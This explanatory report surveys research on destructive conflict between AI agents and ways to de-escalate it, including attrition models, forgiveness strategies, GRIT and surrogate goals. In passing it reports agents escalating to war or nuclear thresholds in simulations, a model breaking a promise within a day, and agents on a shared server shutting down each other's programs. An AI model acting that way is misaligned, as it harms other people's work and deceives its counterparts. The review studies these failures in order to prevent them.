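The two studies suggest that players are more likely to escalate when they know the end is close and have nothing to lose afterwards. A distant end may matter less, since GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games that it knew would stop at turn 40. People who deploy agents can often change these conditions. They can leave a negotiation open-ended, carry an agent's record into its next dealings, or split the stakes evenly after a missed deadline instead of giving everything to whoever is ahead. Neither study tested these changes.

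Deadlines also complicate training. Sonnet looked entirely peaceful in the basic game but went to war in every game with a known length, so a developer who had seen only the basic game would have badly misjudged it.

### Messages

Public messages reduced the war rate in Chupilkin's game from 65% to 42.5%. He attributes the drop to signalling and reciprocity, and the agents did use the messages that way. GPT-5 proposed a rule that anyone who wanted to attack announce it one round ahead, and Sonnet praised each new period of cooperation.

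Nearly all of the improvement came before any agent had read a message, which suggests a different explanation. Agents could not read each other's messages until the period after they were sent, and 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in period 1, as did 51 of the 52 in the basic game. Perhaps agents were less willing to attack when they also had to make a public statement, or when they expected to be able to talk later. Reading messages could hardly have made peace last longer, because peace that survived period 1 nearly always lasted even without messages.

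In Payne's simulation, players made public statements every turn, and most games still ended up at or beyond the nuclear threshold. Of 285 explicit conditional threats, only 27% preceded a de-escalation by the other side. In 18 of the 21 games, accidents made a player's move go further than intended, and only that player was notified. The instructions prompted players to consider telling their opponent about an accident, which might have calmed things down, but no model ever did. Opponents read the accidents as deliberate aggression.

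Messages may have helped in Chupilkin's game and done so little in Payne's because the players stood to gain different things. Both of Chupilkin's agents preferred peace to a mutual attack, so they had a reason to make promises and keep them. Payne's players were fighting over territory that only one of them could hold, so a player who believed an opponent's promise of restraint mostly learned that it was safe to advance.

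Even in Chupilkin's game, messages mainly prevented wars in which both agents attacked. Those wars fell from 27 to 7, but a lone agent still attacked a peaceful opponent in 27 of the 80 games with messages, compared with 25 of the 80 without them.

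## How can an agent tell a destructive spiral from a contest worth continuing?

Some contests reward persistence. A supplier may drop its price at the fifth request, and a rival seller may be a week from giving up. An agent therefore needs a way to judge during a conflict whether to continue.

Under the standard test, the agent ignores what it has already lost, because it can't get that back, and compares what it would lose by fighting one more round with what it would gain on average. If the prize is worth 10 and the rival has a 20% chance of giving up in the next round, the average gain from that round is 2, so the round is worth fighting if the agent's losses in it would be less than 2.

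### The war of attrition

In the 1970s, the biologist John Maynard Smith built a model, called the war of attrition, of animals that fight over territory or mates. Two rivals want the same prize, both lose more the longer they fight, and the first to quit gives up the prize. Unlike bidders in the dollar auction, each rival decides only when to stop.

*Single Equalizer Strategy with no Information Transfer for Conflict Escalation* (Engel and Feigel, 2017) gives the equilibrium for evenly matched rivals. At every moment, each side's rate of quitting equals the current cost of fighting divided by the value of the prize. If the prize is worth 10 and fighting costs each side 1 per unit of time, each quits at a rate of 0.1. The chance that the rival will quit is then worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 per unit of time, which equals the cost of staying.

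When both sides quit at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, fights end at a combined rate of 0.2 and last 5 units on average. Each side loses an average of 5 by fighting, so together they lose 10, the whole value of the prize. Each wins half the time, which is worth 5, so its expected net gain is zero. If they had tossed a coin for the prize at the start, each would have had an expected gain of 5. *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (2022) also finds an expected net gain of zero for equally enduring rivals when conditions change at random during the fight.

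The forward-looking test cannot detect this waste, because staying and quitting are equally good at the start and still equally good after 20 units of time. About one fight in seven lasts longer than 10 units, and in those fights each side spends more than the prize is worth.

The test is more useful against a rival whose quitting rate differs from 0.1. If the rate is 0.15, an agent that stays to the end loses 6.7 on average to win 10. If the rate is 0.05, it loses 20 on average to win 10, so it should leave at once.

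The agent may also be able to settle. If both sides would accept an even split now, the agent can get 5 without fighting, and staying is better only if the rival quits at a rate above 0.2. At a rate of 0.15, the agent is right to prefer fighting to surrender, but both sides would do better still by splitting the prize. An agent that compares fighting only with surrender will therefore stay in some mutually destructive conflicts that it could have settled.

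An agent also needs more and more reason to stay if costs rise during the fight. Engel and Feigel discuss male bowl and doily spiders, which grapple over access to a female's web until one flees or dies. With steady costs, the model predicts that the number of fights still going will fall by a constant percentage per unit of time, but fights between spiders of the same size don't follow that pattern. Engel and Feigel think the costs probably grow as the fight goes on. If the next unit of time costs an agent 2 instead of 1, its rival must be twice as likely to quit in that time to justify staying.

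### What the agent cannot see

The test depends on how likely the rival is to quit, which the rival has good reason to hide, but the agent can learn something from how long the rival has lasted. Suppose half of all rivals are soft and quit at a rate of 0.5, while the other half never quit. At the start, the average rate is 0.25, so an agent that fights gains an expected 2.5 per unit of time and loses 1. The longer the rival goes without surrendering, the more likely it is to be one that never quits. After about 2.8 units, the chance that it is soft has fallen to 20% and the average rate to 0.1, so the agent should leave. An agent that started out 80% sure that its rival was soft would fight for about 5.5 units, twice as long, so overconfidence at the start can do as much harm as bad reasoning later.

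The agent also has to work out what its rival's moves mean. On the shared server, Anthropic's agents mistook one another's ordinary work for sabotage. In 1976, the political scientist Robert Jervis described states making the same mistake. In his spiral model, each state in a security dilemma thinks its own arms are obviously defensive and treats the other's response as proof of aggression. Threats make such a conflict worse, and reassurance can end it.

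Jervis compared the spiral model with the deterrence model, in which one side really is an aggressor and treats concessions as weakness, so firmness is the right response. The same troop movements can fit either model, and a government that acts on the wrong one makes things worse. Jervis also argued that leaders tend to see other states' behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is. An accident then looks like part of a strategy, and the victim retaliates as if it were deliberate.

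### Escalation of commitment

A party with good information may still refuse to stop. In 1976, the psychologist Barry Staw had people play a company's financial executive and give $10 million in research money to one of two divisions. After learning how that division had performed, they split another $20 million between the two. They gave the most to the original division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. This is the classic demonstration of escalation of commitment. In a fight, the same habit would make stopping hardest for the agent that had chosen to start it.

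Language models that make a single decision on their own seem to avoid this bias. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* ran Staw's task on o4-mini, an OpenAI model. When a division did badly, o4-mini gave it $4.65 million of the $20 million if o4-mini had chosen that division and $5.18 million if a predecessor had.

The result changed when the researchers gave the model a personal stake. They told it that it had championed a failing division for over twenty years, that its stock options depended on the division, and that it was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. It then gave the division 69% of the money on average, though the stock options mean some of this may be self-interest. The researchers also report that two agents deciding as equals backed the failing division 99.2% of the time, but the figures for that experiment are inconsistent.

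*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, while the effect in people is about 35 percentage points. However, the model's prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects, and an agent in a fight would have to find that out for itself.

Models have more trouble changing course in tasks with many steps. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had agents answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. Before an agent started, they filled its record with either ten searches that led to a dead end or ten neutral searches of about the same length. Eight of nine models were less likely to change strategy after the dead end than after the neutral searches. The rate of changing strategy was 15 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 5, and for Qwen3-Next it was 23.5% instead of 87%.

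Xiao and Yu detected no difference when they described the earlier work as a previous assistant's instead of the agent's own. Staw's participants seemed to be defending their own choices, but these models were apparently influenced by any earlier work they were shown. If so, telling an agent that somebody else started the fight won't help it stop. Asking a second agent that hasn't read the record might help, because Qwen3-Next always changed strategy when it began with no record.

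Two other studies also found too much persistence. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a task in which it is sometimes better to drop one goal for another. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro held on to their goals about as much as people do, while GPT-5 held on more than people and completed fewer goals.

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) suggests that training can make an agent persist too long. An agent trained on longer runs was better at recovering from setbacks, but it also kept editing scripts that already worked and sometimes broke them. On one task, it succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts and averaged 23 steps, while a version trained on shorter runs succeeded in 5 of 8 and averaged 13. Eight attempts are too few to show which version was more reliable, but the broken scripts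 illustrate the risk. Training agents for long jobs may make them more stubborn in general.

None of these tasks included a rival. In a real fight, the other side might be about to quit, which gives an agent one more reason to continue.

### When people see the trap

People in long wars often look for a way out only after the fighting has become unbearable. In the 1980s, the political scientist William Zartman argued that a conflict is ripe for negotiation when the parties are in a mutually hurting stalemate, in which neither can win by escalating and the deadlock is painful for both. They must also believe a negotiated way out exists.

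El Salvador's civil war is a common example. In November 1989, the rebels launched their biggest offensive and took parts of the capital, but the population didn't rise up in support. The army had failed to defeat the rebels after almost a decade of war. Talks led by the United Nations began the next year, and the two sides signed a peace agreement in January 1992.

Critics object that it is easy to call a stalemate ripe for negotiation after talks have succeeded. Zartman answered that ripeness depends on whether the parties themselves see the stalemate, and that observers can look for signs of this in advance. He also accepted that a hurting stalemate doesn't guarantee negotiations, and that pain can make some parties more determined to fight.

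A stalemate will hurt an AI agent only if its developers penalize it for the computing time and money it uses and the damage it does to other people's work. Even then, the agent should try to notice a destructive spiral earlier than the Salvadoran parties did, because most of the damage has been done by the time a stalemate hurts.

### Signs an agent could monitor

An agent could watch for four signs during a contest. Each can also appear when nothing is wrong.

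| Sign | What to measure | Harmless activity that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated mutual reversals | How often each side undoes the other's work | Two programs updating a notice as the facts change |
| Rising cost per round | Time, money or computation spent on each exchange | A job whose last steps are the hardest |
| No progress on the task | Distance from the principal's goal, checked at intervals | Waiting for an approval or a long test |
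| Moves explained only by the rival's last move | Whether the agent would have made the move if the rival had done nothing | Haggling, where each offer answers the last one |

An agent can check its own moves for the last sign without knowing its rival's intentions. If its task is to install a backend and its last ten actions all shut down someone else's programs, it is no longer doing its task. But an agent whose record is full of fighting may judge that record poorly, given what Xiao and Yu found. A separate program could count these actions and alert the agent or its principal.

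### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia offers a large test of the first sign. Its volunteers run bots, simple programs that make routine edits such as repairing links, and the site records every change. A revert is an edit that restores an earlier version of a page, undoing the changes made since.

*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes et al., 2016) treated reverts as disagreements and examined ten years of them across 13 language editions of Wikipedia. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while human editors reverted one another about three times each. Bots make far more edits than people do, so the gap doesn't mean that they are more prone to conflict. But some pairs of bots reverted each other for years, and the paper concluded that even bots designed to be helpful can end up in continuous disagreement.

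They used three measures that a monitoring program could adopt:

- Latency is the typical time between one revert and the next.
- Imbalance is the share of reverts that the other side has not matched.
- Reciprocity is how often the turn passes from one side to the other. If A and B alternate for six reverts, the turn passes five times out of a possible five, for a score of 1. If A makes three in a row and then B makes three, the score is 0.2.

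In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) looked at what the bots were doing and reached a very different conclusion. In March 2013, for example, Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days. It was removing links that a new central database had made unnecessary, and Wikipedia's bot approvals group had approved the job in advance.

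In another case, human editors changed the title of an article on relations between Japan and the United States and later changed it back. After each change, a different bot updated a page that redirected readers to the article. The second bot's edit counted as a revert of the first's, though both ran the same code for the same purpose.

Across seven language editions of Wikipedia, when one bot reverted another on an article, the second bot did not revert it back on the same page in 93.9% of cases. Tsvetkova and colleagues had found mutual reverts in 46% of bot pairs on the English edition, but they compared the bots' records across all pages. Two bots that each cleaned up the other's edits on different pages would count as a mutual pair, even if neither had ever reverted the other in response.

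Geiger and Halfaker used the notes that bots leave with their edits to sort the reverts by purpose. They estimated that about 0.5% of the reverts were real conflict, and at most 4%. They also examined a more suspicious group, reverts made within 180 days of the original edit where the same two bots were involved in more than one revert on the same page. Only 3,007 of these 30,642 reverts, about one in ten, were possible fights. An agent that left whenever it saw repeated reversals would nearly always have been wrong.

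The real fights varied in speed. In July 2016, CyberBot II was supposed to add archive links to references, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, CyberBot II deleted it again, and on one page this happened 41 times in four days. CyberBot II's notes still described these edits as rescuing sources, so a monitor that relied on stated purposes would have missed the fault. Mathbot and FrescoBot, which wrote the same link in different ways, also reverted each other 41 times, but over two and a half years, so an alarm for rapid exchanges that caught the first fight would have missed this one.

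The trigger for each edit is more informative than the number of edits. DarknessBot edited the Japan page because a person had changed the article's title, while AnomieBOT kept editing because CyberBot II kept breaking the same reference. In every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedia's volunteers had already found and resolved the problem, though sometimes slowly.

### The cost of false alarms

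When destructive spirals are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong in most of the cases it flags. Suppose an agent enters 1,000 disputes, of which 50 are destructive, and its detector catches 90% of the destructive ones but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The detector will flag 45 disputes correctly and 95 wrongly, so if the agent leaves every dispute it flags, 95 of its 140 exits will be mistakes.

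The same detector does much better or worse depending on how common spirals are:

| Share of disputes that are destructive | Exits per 1,000 disputes | Share of exits that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 104 | 4% |
| 5% | 140 | 32% |
| 50% | 500 | 90% |

Developers could easily overestimate how well a detector will do in ordinary work if they tune it on staged fights like Anthropic's, where nearly every run contains a conflict.

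A detector that is usually wrong when it triggers an exit can still be worth having if spirals do enough damage. Suppose each correct exit saves the agent 20 units. In the example with 140 exits, the 45 correct ones save 900 in total. If each good contest the agent abandons would have brought it 5, the 95 wrong exits lose 475, and the detector is a net gain. If each would have brought 15, they lose 1,425, and the agent would do better without the detector.

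Developers can also decide in advance how many worthwhile contests they are willing to let an agent abandon by mistake. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes a detector that lets users set a similar tradeoff for agents working alone. In the early rounds of a task, it uses the model's internal activity to predict the chance of failure and stops the run if that chance is too high. The user chooses what share of the runs that would have succeeded must be allowed to continue, and the system sets its thresholds to match.

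Suppose adjusting a conflict detector so that the agent stayed in 99% of the 950 good contests reduced the share of spirals it caught from 90% to 50%. The agent would then make 25 correct exits and about 10 wrong ones. If each correct exit saved 20 and each wrong one lost 15, the agent would gain about 360 overall. With the more sensitive detector, it would lose 525.

Thresholds for quitting are harder to set in conflicts because an agent that leaves never finds out whether its rival was about to quit. Developers could find out in simulations by replaying the dispute with the agent staying.

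The agent also doesn't have to leave whenever an alarm goes off. It could first ask the other party what it is trying to do, much as Wikipedia's volunteers wrote to the owner of a misbehaving bot. Asking an unnecessary question after each of 95 false alarms would do far less harm than abandoning the contest each time.

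## How can an agent back down without inviting exploitation?

Leaving a destructive fight usually helps an agent in that fight, but opponents who learn that it leaves can exploit it later. In Chicken, a driver facing someone who won't swerve does better to swerve. An opponent who knows in advance that the driver will swerve can drive straight without any risk and get a payoff of 5, compared with 3 if both swerve.

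### The case against a yielding agent

A language model's readiness to back down is easy to discover, whereas a person's may be known only to a few acquaintances. Anyone who can buy access to the model can stage a thousand disputes and see which threats work, and every copy of the model has the same weakness.

The damage can also spread beyond the model's own users. Suppose nine in ten agents always swerve, the tenth always drives on, and they meet at random. Agents that drive on get an average payoff of 4.5, while those that swerve get 2.8. Firms would have reason to keep switching to the aggressive kind until only a third of agents swerved. At that point both kinds would average 1.67 and four in nine meetings would end in a crash, the same rate as when drivers choose at random.

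Each of these concessions is sensible when the agent makes it, so reasoning more carefully about the current dispute won't solve the problem. Fear of exploitation alone can also cause fights. As DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, an agent could promise to drop its demand whenever it clashed with another's. But it might stick to an unconditional demand if it expected opponents to respond to that promise by demanding more.

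### Forgiving mistakes

Tit for Tat is hard to exploit because it answers every defection with another, but it is bad at ending fights that start by accident. Suppose each move has a small chance of being the opposite of what the player intended. One accident sends two Tit for Tat players into alternating retaliation, and another may restore cooperation or tip them both into constant defection. Over a long game, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes, so they average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by always cooperating. Making errors rarer delays this but doesn't change the long-run average.

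If errors only turn cooperation into defection, the pair ends up defecting permanently, and each agent gets a payoff of 1 per round. The same happens to agents that sometimes see sabotage where there is none but never miss real sabotage.

A more generous version of the strategy lets some defections pass. In 1992, the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out how many it can afford to forgive. Suppose an agent always answers cooperation with cooperation, and answers a defection with cooperation with probability *q*. An opponent has two main ways to take advantage:

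- It can defect once and then go back to cooperating. It gains 2 at first, by getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round the agent retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, which costs the opponent 3. Defecting doesn't pay if 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, so *q* can be at most one third.
- It can defect every round. It then gets 5 when the agent forgives and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 1 + 4*q*. That is no better than 3 if *q* is at most one half.

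The safe limit is the smaller of the two, one third. Two agents that forgive at this rate recover quickly from mistakes, because an accidental defection leads to only two acts of retaliation on average. If 1% of moves go wrong, each agent averages about 2.97 points a round.

Nowak and Sigmund also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Strategies that almost always defected did well at first. A strategy close to Tit for Tat then displaced them, and a generous one, which forgave about a third of defections, finally took over. The generous strategy could survive only after a stricter one had removed the defectors, so the right amount of forgiveness depends on which other strategies are in the population.

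How often an agent can safely forgive defections also depends on how long the relationship will last. If each round is followed by another with probability *p*, the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3*p*). An agent can safely forgive about a quarter of defections at *p* = 0.9, and none at *p* = 2/3.

Chicken leaves even less room for forgiveness. Driving on once raises a driver's payoff by 2, and swerving while the other driver retaliates lowers it by only 2, because a driver who swerves still gets 1. A single round of retaliation therefore only cancels the gain, and any forgiveness makes the offence worthwhile. An agent that retaliates for two rounds can forgive half of all offences without making them worthwhile.

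### Making amends

Contrite Tit for Tat puts the burden of ending the fight on the player who started it. A player who defects without provocation loses its good standing, and it must cooperate to win it back, even while the other retaliates. The retaliating player keeps its good standing. If A defects by accident, the two strategies go like this:

| Round | Two Tit for Tat players | Two contrite players |
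|---|---|---|
| 1 | A defects, B cooperates | A defects, B cooperates |
| 2 | A cooperates, B defects | A cooperates, B defects |
| 3 | A defects, B cooperates | Both cooperate |
| 4 | A cooperates, B defects | Both cooperate |

The contrite players each get 5 over the first two rounds instead of 6, and then they cooperate again. Somebody who defects on purpose gets the same 5, so the strategy lets players recover from accidents without rewarding attacks. In 1995, Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod reran Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with errors added. When they let successful strategies spread, Contrite Tit for Tat eventually made up most of the population.

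Contrition works only if both players agree on what happened. If B wrongly believes that A defected, B thinks it is justified in retaliating. A knows it did nothing wrong, so it sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates too. Neither thinks it has anything to make up for. This happened to Anthropic's agents on the shared server when they mistook one another's work for sabotage. Generosity works better in such misunderstandings because it doesn't depend on who is to blame. A log that every agent can read but none can alter would help a contrite agent by letting both sides check who acted first.

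### Small concessions, announced in advance

Forgiveness keeps an occasional clash from growing, but two parties that have been fighting for a long time may have no cooperation to return to. The psychologist Charles Osgood had the Cold War in mind when he proposed graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT) in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962).

An agent can announce a small concession, explain that it is meant to reduce tension, and carry it out on schedule even if the other side has promised nothing in return. The concession must be easy to check and must leave the agent able to retaliate. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. If it attacks, the agent responds at the same level and tries again later. The other side can judge the agent by its actions, so it doesn't have to rely on promises like the one GPT-5.6 Sol broke within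 a day in Vending-Bench Arena.

Suppose two agents are stuck in mutual defection, earning 1 point each per round, with 33 rounds to go. One announces that it will cooperate for the next three rounds whatever happens. If the other keeps defecting, the first agent loses 3 points. If both then cooperate for the remaining 30 rounds, each gains 2 points a round, or 60 in total, so the offer is worth making if it has more than a 5% chance of success. An opponent that exploits the three rounds and keeps defecting gains 12 points but forgoes the 60 it would have gained from cooperation.

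On a shared server, an agent could announce a ten-minute pause and switch off the program that attacks its rival's software, while keeping its own access to the machine. It shouldn't give up that access first, because the rival could then lock it out for good.

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from the psychologist Svenn Lindskold and colleagues, who in the 1970s and 1980s had people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against programmed opponents. Announcing cooperative intentions increased cooperation, and repeated conciliatory moves increased trust. In several of the experiments, GRIT drew more cooperation than Tit for Tat did, even from people who had been competing hard.

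Keeping the power to retaliate also made exploitation less likely. In a 1965 experiment by Gerald Shure, Robert Meeker and Earle Hansford, by contrast, people competed for a shared communication channel with a partner who refused on principle to use force. Most kept taking the channel by force, including some who hadn't intended to at first.

These were mostly students playing for small stakes. The usual historical example is from June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union responded with gestures of its own, and the two countries signed a partial test ban that August. But the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments eight months before Kennedy's announcement, so the treaty can't be credited to the announcement alone. Language models may need training to try anything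 similar. In Payne's 21 nuclear crises, no model chose any of the eight concessions available, though the rules gave them little reason to.

### Threatening something harmless

An agent can also bargain exactly as before but arrange for failed negotiations to do less harm. Some of Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents did something like this when they settled their fight over the server with a performance contest. DiGiovanni gives the older precedents of single combat between champions and counting coup, in which Plains Indian warriors won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

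If talks fail 20% of the time and each side loses 10 per failure, each side loses 2 on average. If each side loses only 1 per failure, that average falls to 0.2. Neither side concedes anything to achieve this, so an aggressor gains no advantage from it, provided that both sides bargain as they did before.

A surrogate goal applies this idea to threats. Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann coined the name a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice tells Bob's agent to leave a market, or she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. Bob could have told his agent beforehand to treat Alice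 burning $100 of her own money as exactly as bad as $100 of attack ads. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. The agent is as likely to give in as before, so she loses nothing by switching. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she is $100 poorer and Bob's business is unharmed.

An agent that refused every threat would also protect Bob once Alice learned about it, but it would leave Alice worse off, so she would have reason to oppose the policy. With a surrogate goal, her threats are as likely to succeed as before. But she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since both work equally well. DiGiovanni's version makes the agent care slightly more about the surrogate than about the real target, so threatening the surrogate works slightly better.

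### A war without weapons

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents settle disputes that leaves no principal worse off, however the bargaining goes. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the general idea with a dispute between two countries over an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a delegate to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. Being armed is better whatever the other country does, so both delegates will send armies. The remaining choice, whether to demand the desert, is close to a game of Chicken, because the countries go to war if both demand it.

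The two parliaments can improve on this without knowing how their delegates will play:

1. They forbid their delegates to send an army, each on condition that the other does the same.
2. They tell the delegates to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as a war.
3. The delegates now face the same choices with the same scores as before, so they should decide in the same way.
4. If they would have gone to war, they now make clashing demands without armies, which harms neither country.

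The table gives the real payoffs to the two countries:

| What the delegates do | Default, with armies | New instructions, without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 (the delegates count it as −3, −3) |
| A demands, B refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A refrains, B demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Only the outcome of the war has changed. In the equilibrium where each delegate makes a demand one time in four, they clash one time in sixteen, and the new instructions raise each country's average from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't have to estimate how likely a clash is, because no row of the table is worse than before. But they must assume that delegates play two games with the same structure in the same way. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that looks only at its scores, but less so for one that knows the war isn't real.

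### What the other side has to check

Alice will switch to the harmless threat only if she trusts that Bob's agent really minds it. The countries in the desert dispute need proof even more, because a country that secretly sent an army against an unarmed rival would get 5 and leave the rival with −5. Each side therefore has to check what the other's agent can do and what it has been told to value. A developer could publish an agent's instructions, but the other side would still need evidence that the agent it faced followed them.

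Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds the problem of private information. Usually, neither side knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the one making it. If Bob chooses a surrogate and threats against it are too difficult for Alice to carry out, she will go back to threatening his business.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't require looking inside anybody's agent. The players first promise what they will really do for each combination of choices in a token game, in which they only write their choices on slips of paper. After they have played the token game and then acted for real, anybody can check whether they did what they promised, so a court or the players' own reputations can enforce the promises.

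A later paper, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), applies this to Chicken. In its version of the game, a crash gives each driver a payoff of −9. If one driver dares and the other swerves, they get 5 and 1, and if both swerve, they get 3 each. If each driver is confident of getting 5, no fixed split will satisfy both, because that would take a total of 10 and their payoffs never add up to more than 6.

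The drivers can still gain by selling a promise to an outsider. They promise that if both write "dare", they will both swerve and pay the outsider 24 between them, which leaves each at −9, the same as in a crash. They also arrange for every other combination to keep its original payoffs. If the outsider expects each driver to dare one time in six, the chance that both dare is one in 36, so the promise is worth about 0.67. The drivers share what the outsider pays for it whatever happens, and nobody crashes. Daring is as risky for each driver as before, so neither has a reason to do it more often.

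The drivers must not influence the price by changing how they play, and they must be able to pay. For AI agents, this means their principals would have to stake real money. In tests on random games, payments between players made safe Pareto improvements much more common, but also tended to make it harder to agree on one, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

### Would cheaper failures make agents bolder?

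The saving of 1.8 holds only if nobody bargains differently once failure does less damage. People with insurance sometimes take more risks, and an agent might likewise demand more. Suppose the other side demands 3 more than before, and the agent gives in during the 80% of talks that still succeed. The agent then loses 2.4 on average through worse terms, which is more than the 1.8 it saves, so making failure less damaging has made the agent easier to exploit.

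DiGiovanni expects agents to join such schemes only if joining doesn't raise the demands they face, and describes two conditions that might ensure this. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same whether or not its counterpart joins. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known all along that the counterpart would stay out. An agent that asks everybody for 60% of a prize, because it expects failures to do little harm, satisfies participation independence. But if it would have asked for 50% had it known the counterpart would stay out, it violates foreknowledge independence and will clash more often with agents that don't use the scheme.

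The order of training may matter. If developers give an agent a surrogate goal before it settles on its demands, it chooses those demands while it still has something to lose from a clash. If the demands come first, an agent or developer with nothing at stake might set them too high.

Agents could also fail to agree on which safe Pareto improvement to use. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé propose renegotiation as a partial solution in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). The agents make their original demands, and if these clash, each proposes a set of less harmful outcomes. They then choose an outcome that appears in both sets.

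*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, explains how far this can limit the damage. Suppose giving in completely would leave a party with 0 and a war would leave both with −10. If both use the right kind of renegotiation, neither ends up below 0. An agent can offer this fallback without encouraging aggression because it leaves the opponent no better off than giving in would have. The result requires that both agents commit at the same time, can read each other's commitments, and don't expect using the scheme to provoke harsher demands. DiGiovanni has since pointed out that one of the published procedures offers the fallback too freely, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but nobody has formally confirmed it.

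### Surrogate goals in language models

In a 2026 paper, Oesterheld and colleagues gave language models surrogate goals, which they believe no one had done before. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the matching version, the company threatens to burn its own money. A good implementation makes the model give in to both threats equally often without changing its other behaviour.

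The simplest method, a prompt that explained surrogate goals, worked poorly. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on about two thirds of the scenarios worked well on the rest. So did a method that used three separate requests. In the first, the model decided whether a message contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote the message as an ordinary threat in the second. In the third, which didn't mention surrogate goals, the model decided how to respond. The separation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in to it.

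The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. The researchers tested whether models became too likely to stop money from burning when nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed behaviour in these cases by 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9. With GPT-3.5, however, the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, because the model refused to rewrite many of the threats.

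The experiment covered only the target's side. No threatener had to decide whether to believe the surrogate goal, and the models could only give in or refuse. The models, which also included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. In early trials, even strong models were often as likely to give in to a pointless threat, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as to a real one. The researchers had to add instructions to stop this. An opponent could exploit a model like that without the ability to do harm, so developers may have to fix such basic weaknesses first.

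Work on newer models has only begun. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports a first evaluation of whether models make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements later. The group said it was also building a test of how well models reason about these improvements. DiGiovanni's impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about them, even when given a lot of background.

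### Strangers, partners and opponents that adapt

The exploitation objection is weak when an agent deals with the same partner repeatedly. The agent can retaliate when the partner takes advantage, forgive some offences and make amends for its own. If the two have been fighting for a long time, GRIT gives the agent a low-risk way to find out whether the partner wants to stop. Most conflicts between agents that share an office's servers or files could involve repeated partners, provided the agents keep a record of past dealings.

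Forgiveness depends on the prospect of future cooperation, so it doesn't help with a stranger the agent will meet only once. GRIT may still help if the dispute has many small steps, as the server fights did, but not if the first hostile move ends it. A surrogate goal suits a single meeting better, and it does no harm if the stranger has never heard of it, because the agent still responds to ordinary threats as it always did. But the agent gains from it only if the stranger knows about the goal and believes it is real. A marketplace could help by certifying agents' goals, or by publishing their records so that an agent that cheated one stranger would find it harder to deal with the next.

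An opponent that studies the agent's policy is the hardest case, because it can learn how many offences the agent forgives and raise its demands when failures do little harm. Stastny and colleagues found a related trade-off in trained agents, where those that cooperated with more kinds of partner were also easier to exploit. The agent needs a policy that remains safe when the opponent knows it.

One such policy is to back down only some of the time. In 2013 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested such a rule for agents that disagree about what is fair, and Clifton cites it as an example of a more sophisticated approach to commitments. An agent accepts an unfair offer just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing on average by making it. Suppose a driver in Chicken can see what the other driver is doing. The first driver always swerves if the other swerves, and swerves with probability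 *s* if the other drives on. The other driver then gets 5*s* on average by driving on and 3 by swerving, so swerving is slightly better if *s* is just under 60%.

This deterrence leaves the agent worse off against an opponent that drives on regardless. The agent averages about 0.6 instead of the 1 it would get by always swerving, and the two crash about 40% of the time. Against an opponent that adapts, it gets 3 instead of 1. Overall, it does better than it would by always swerving if more than one in six of the opponents that would exploit a yielding agent are willing to change their behaviour.

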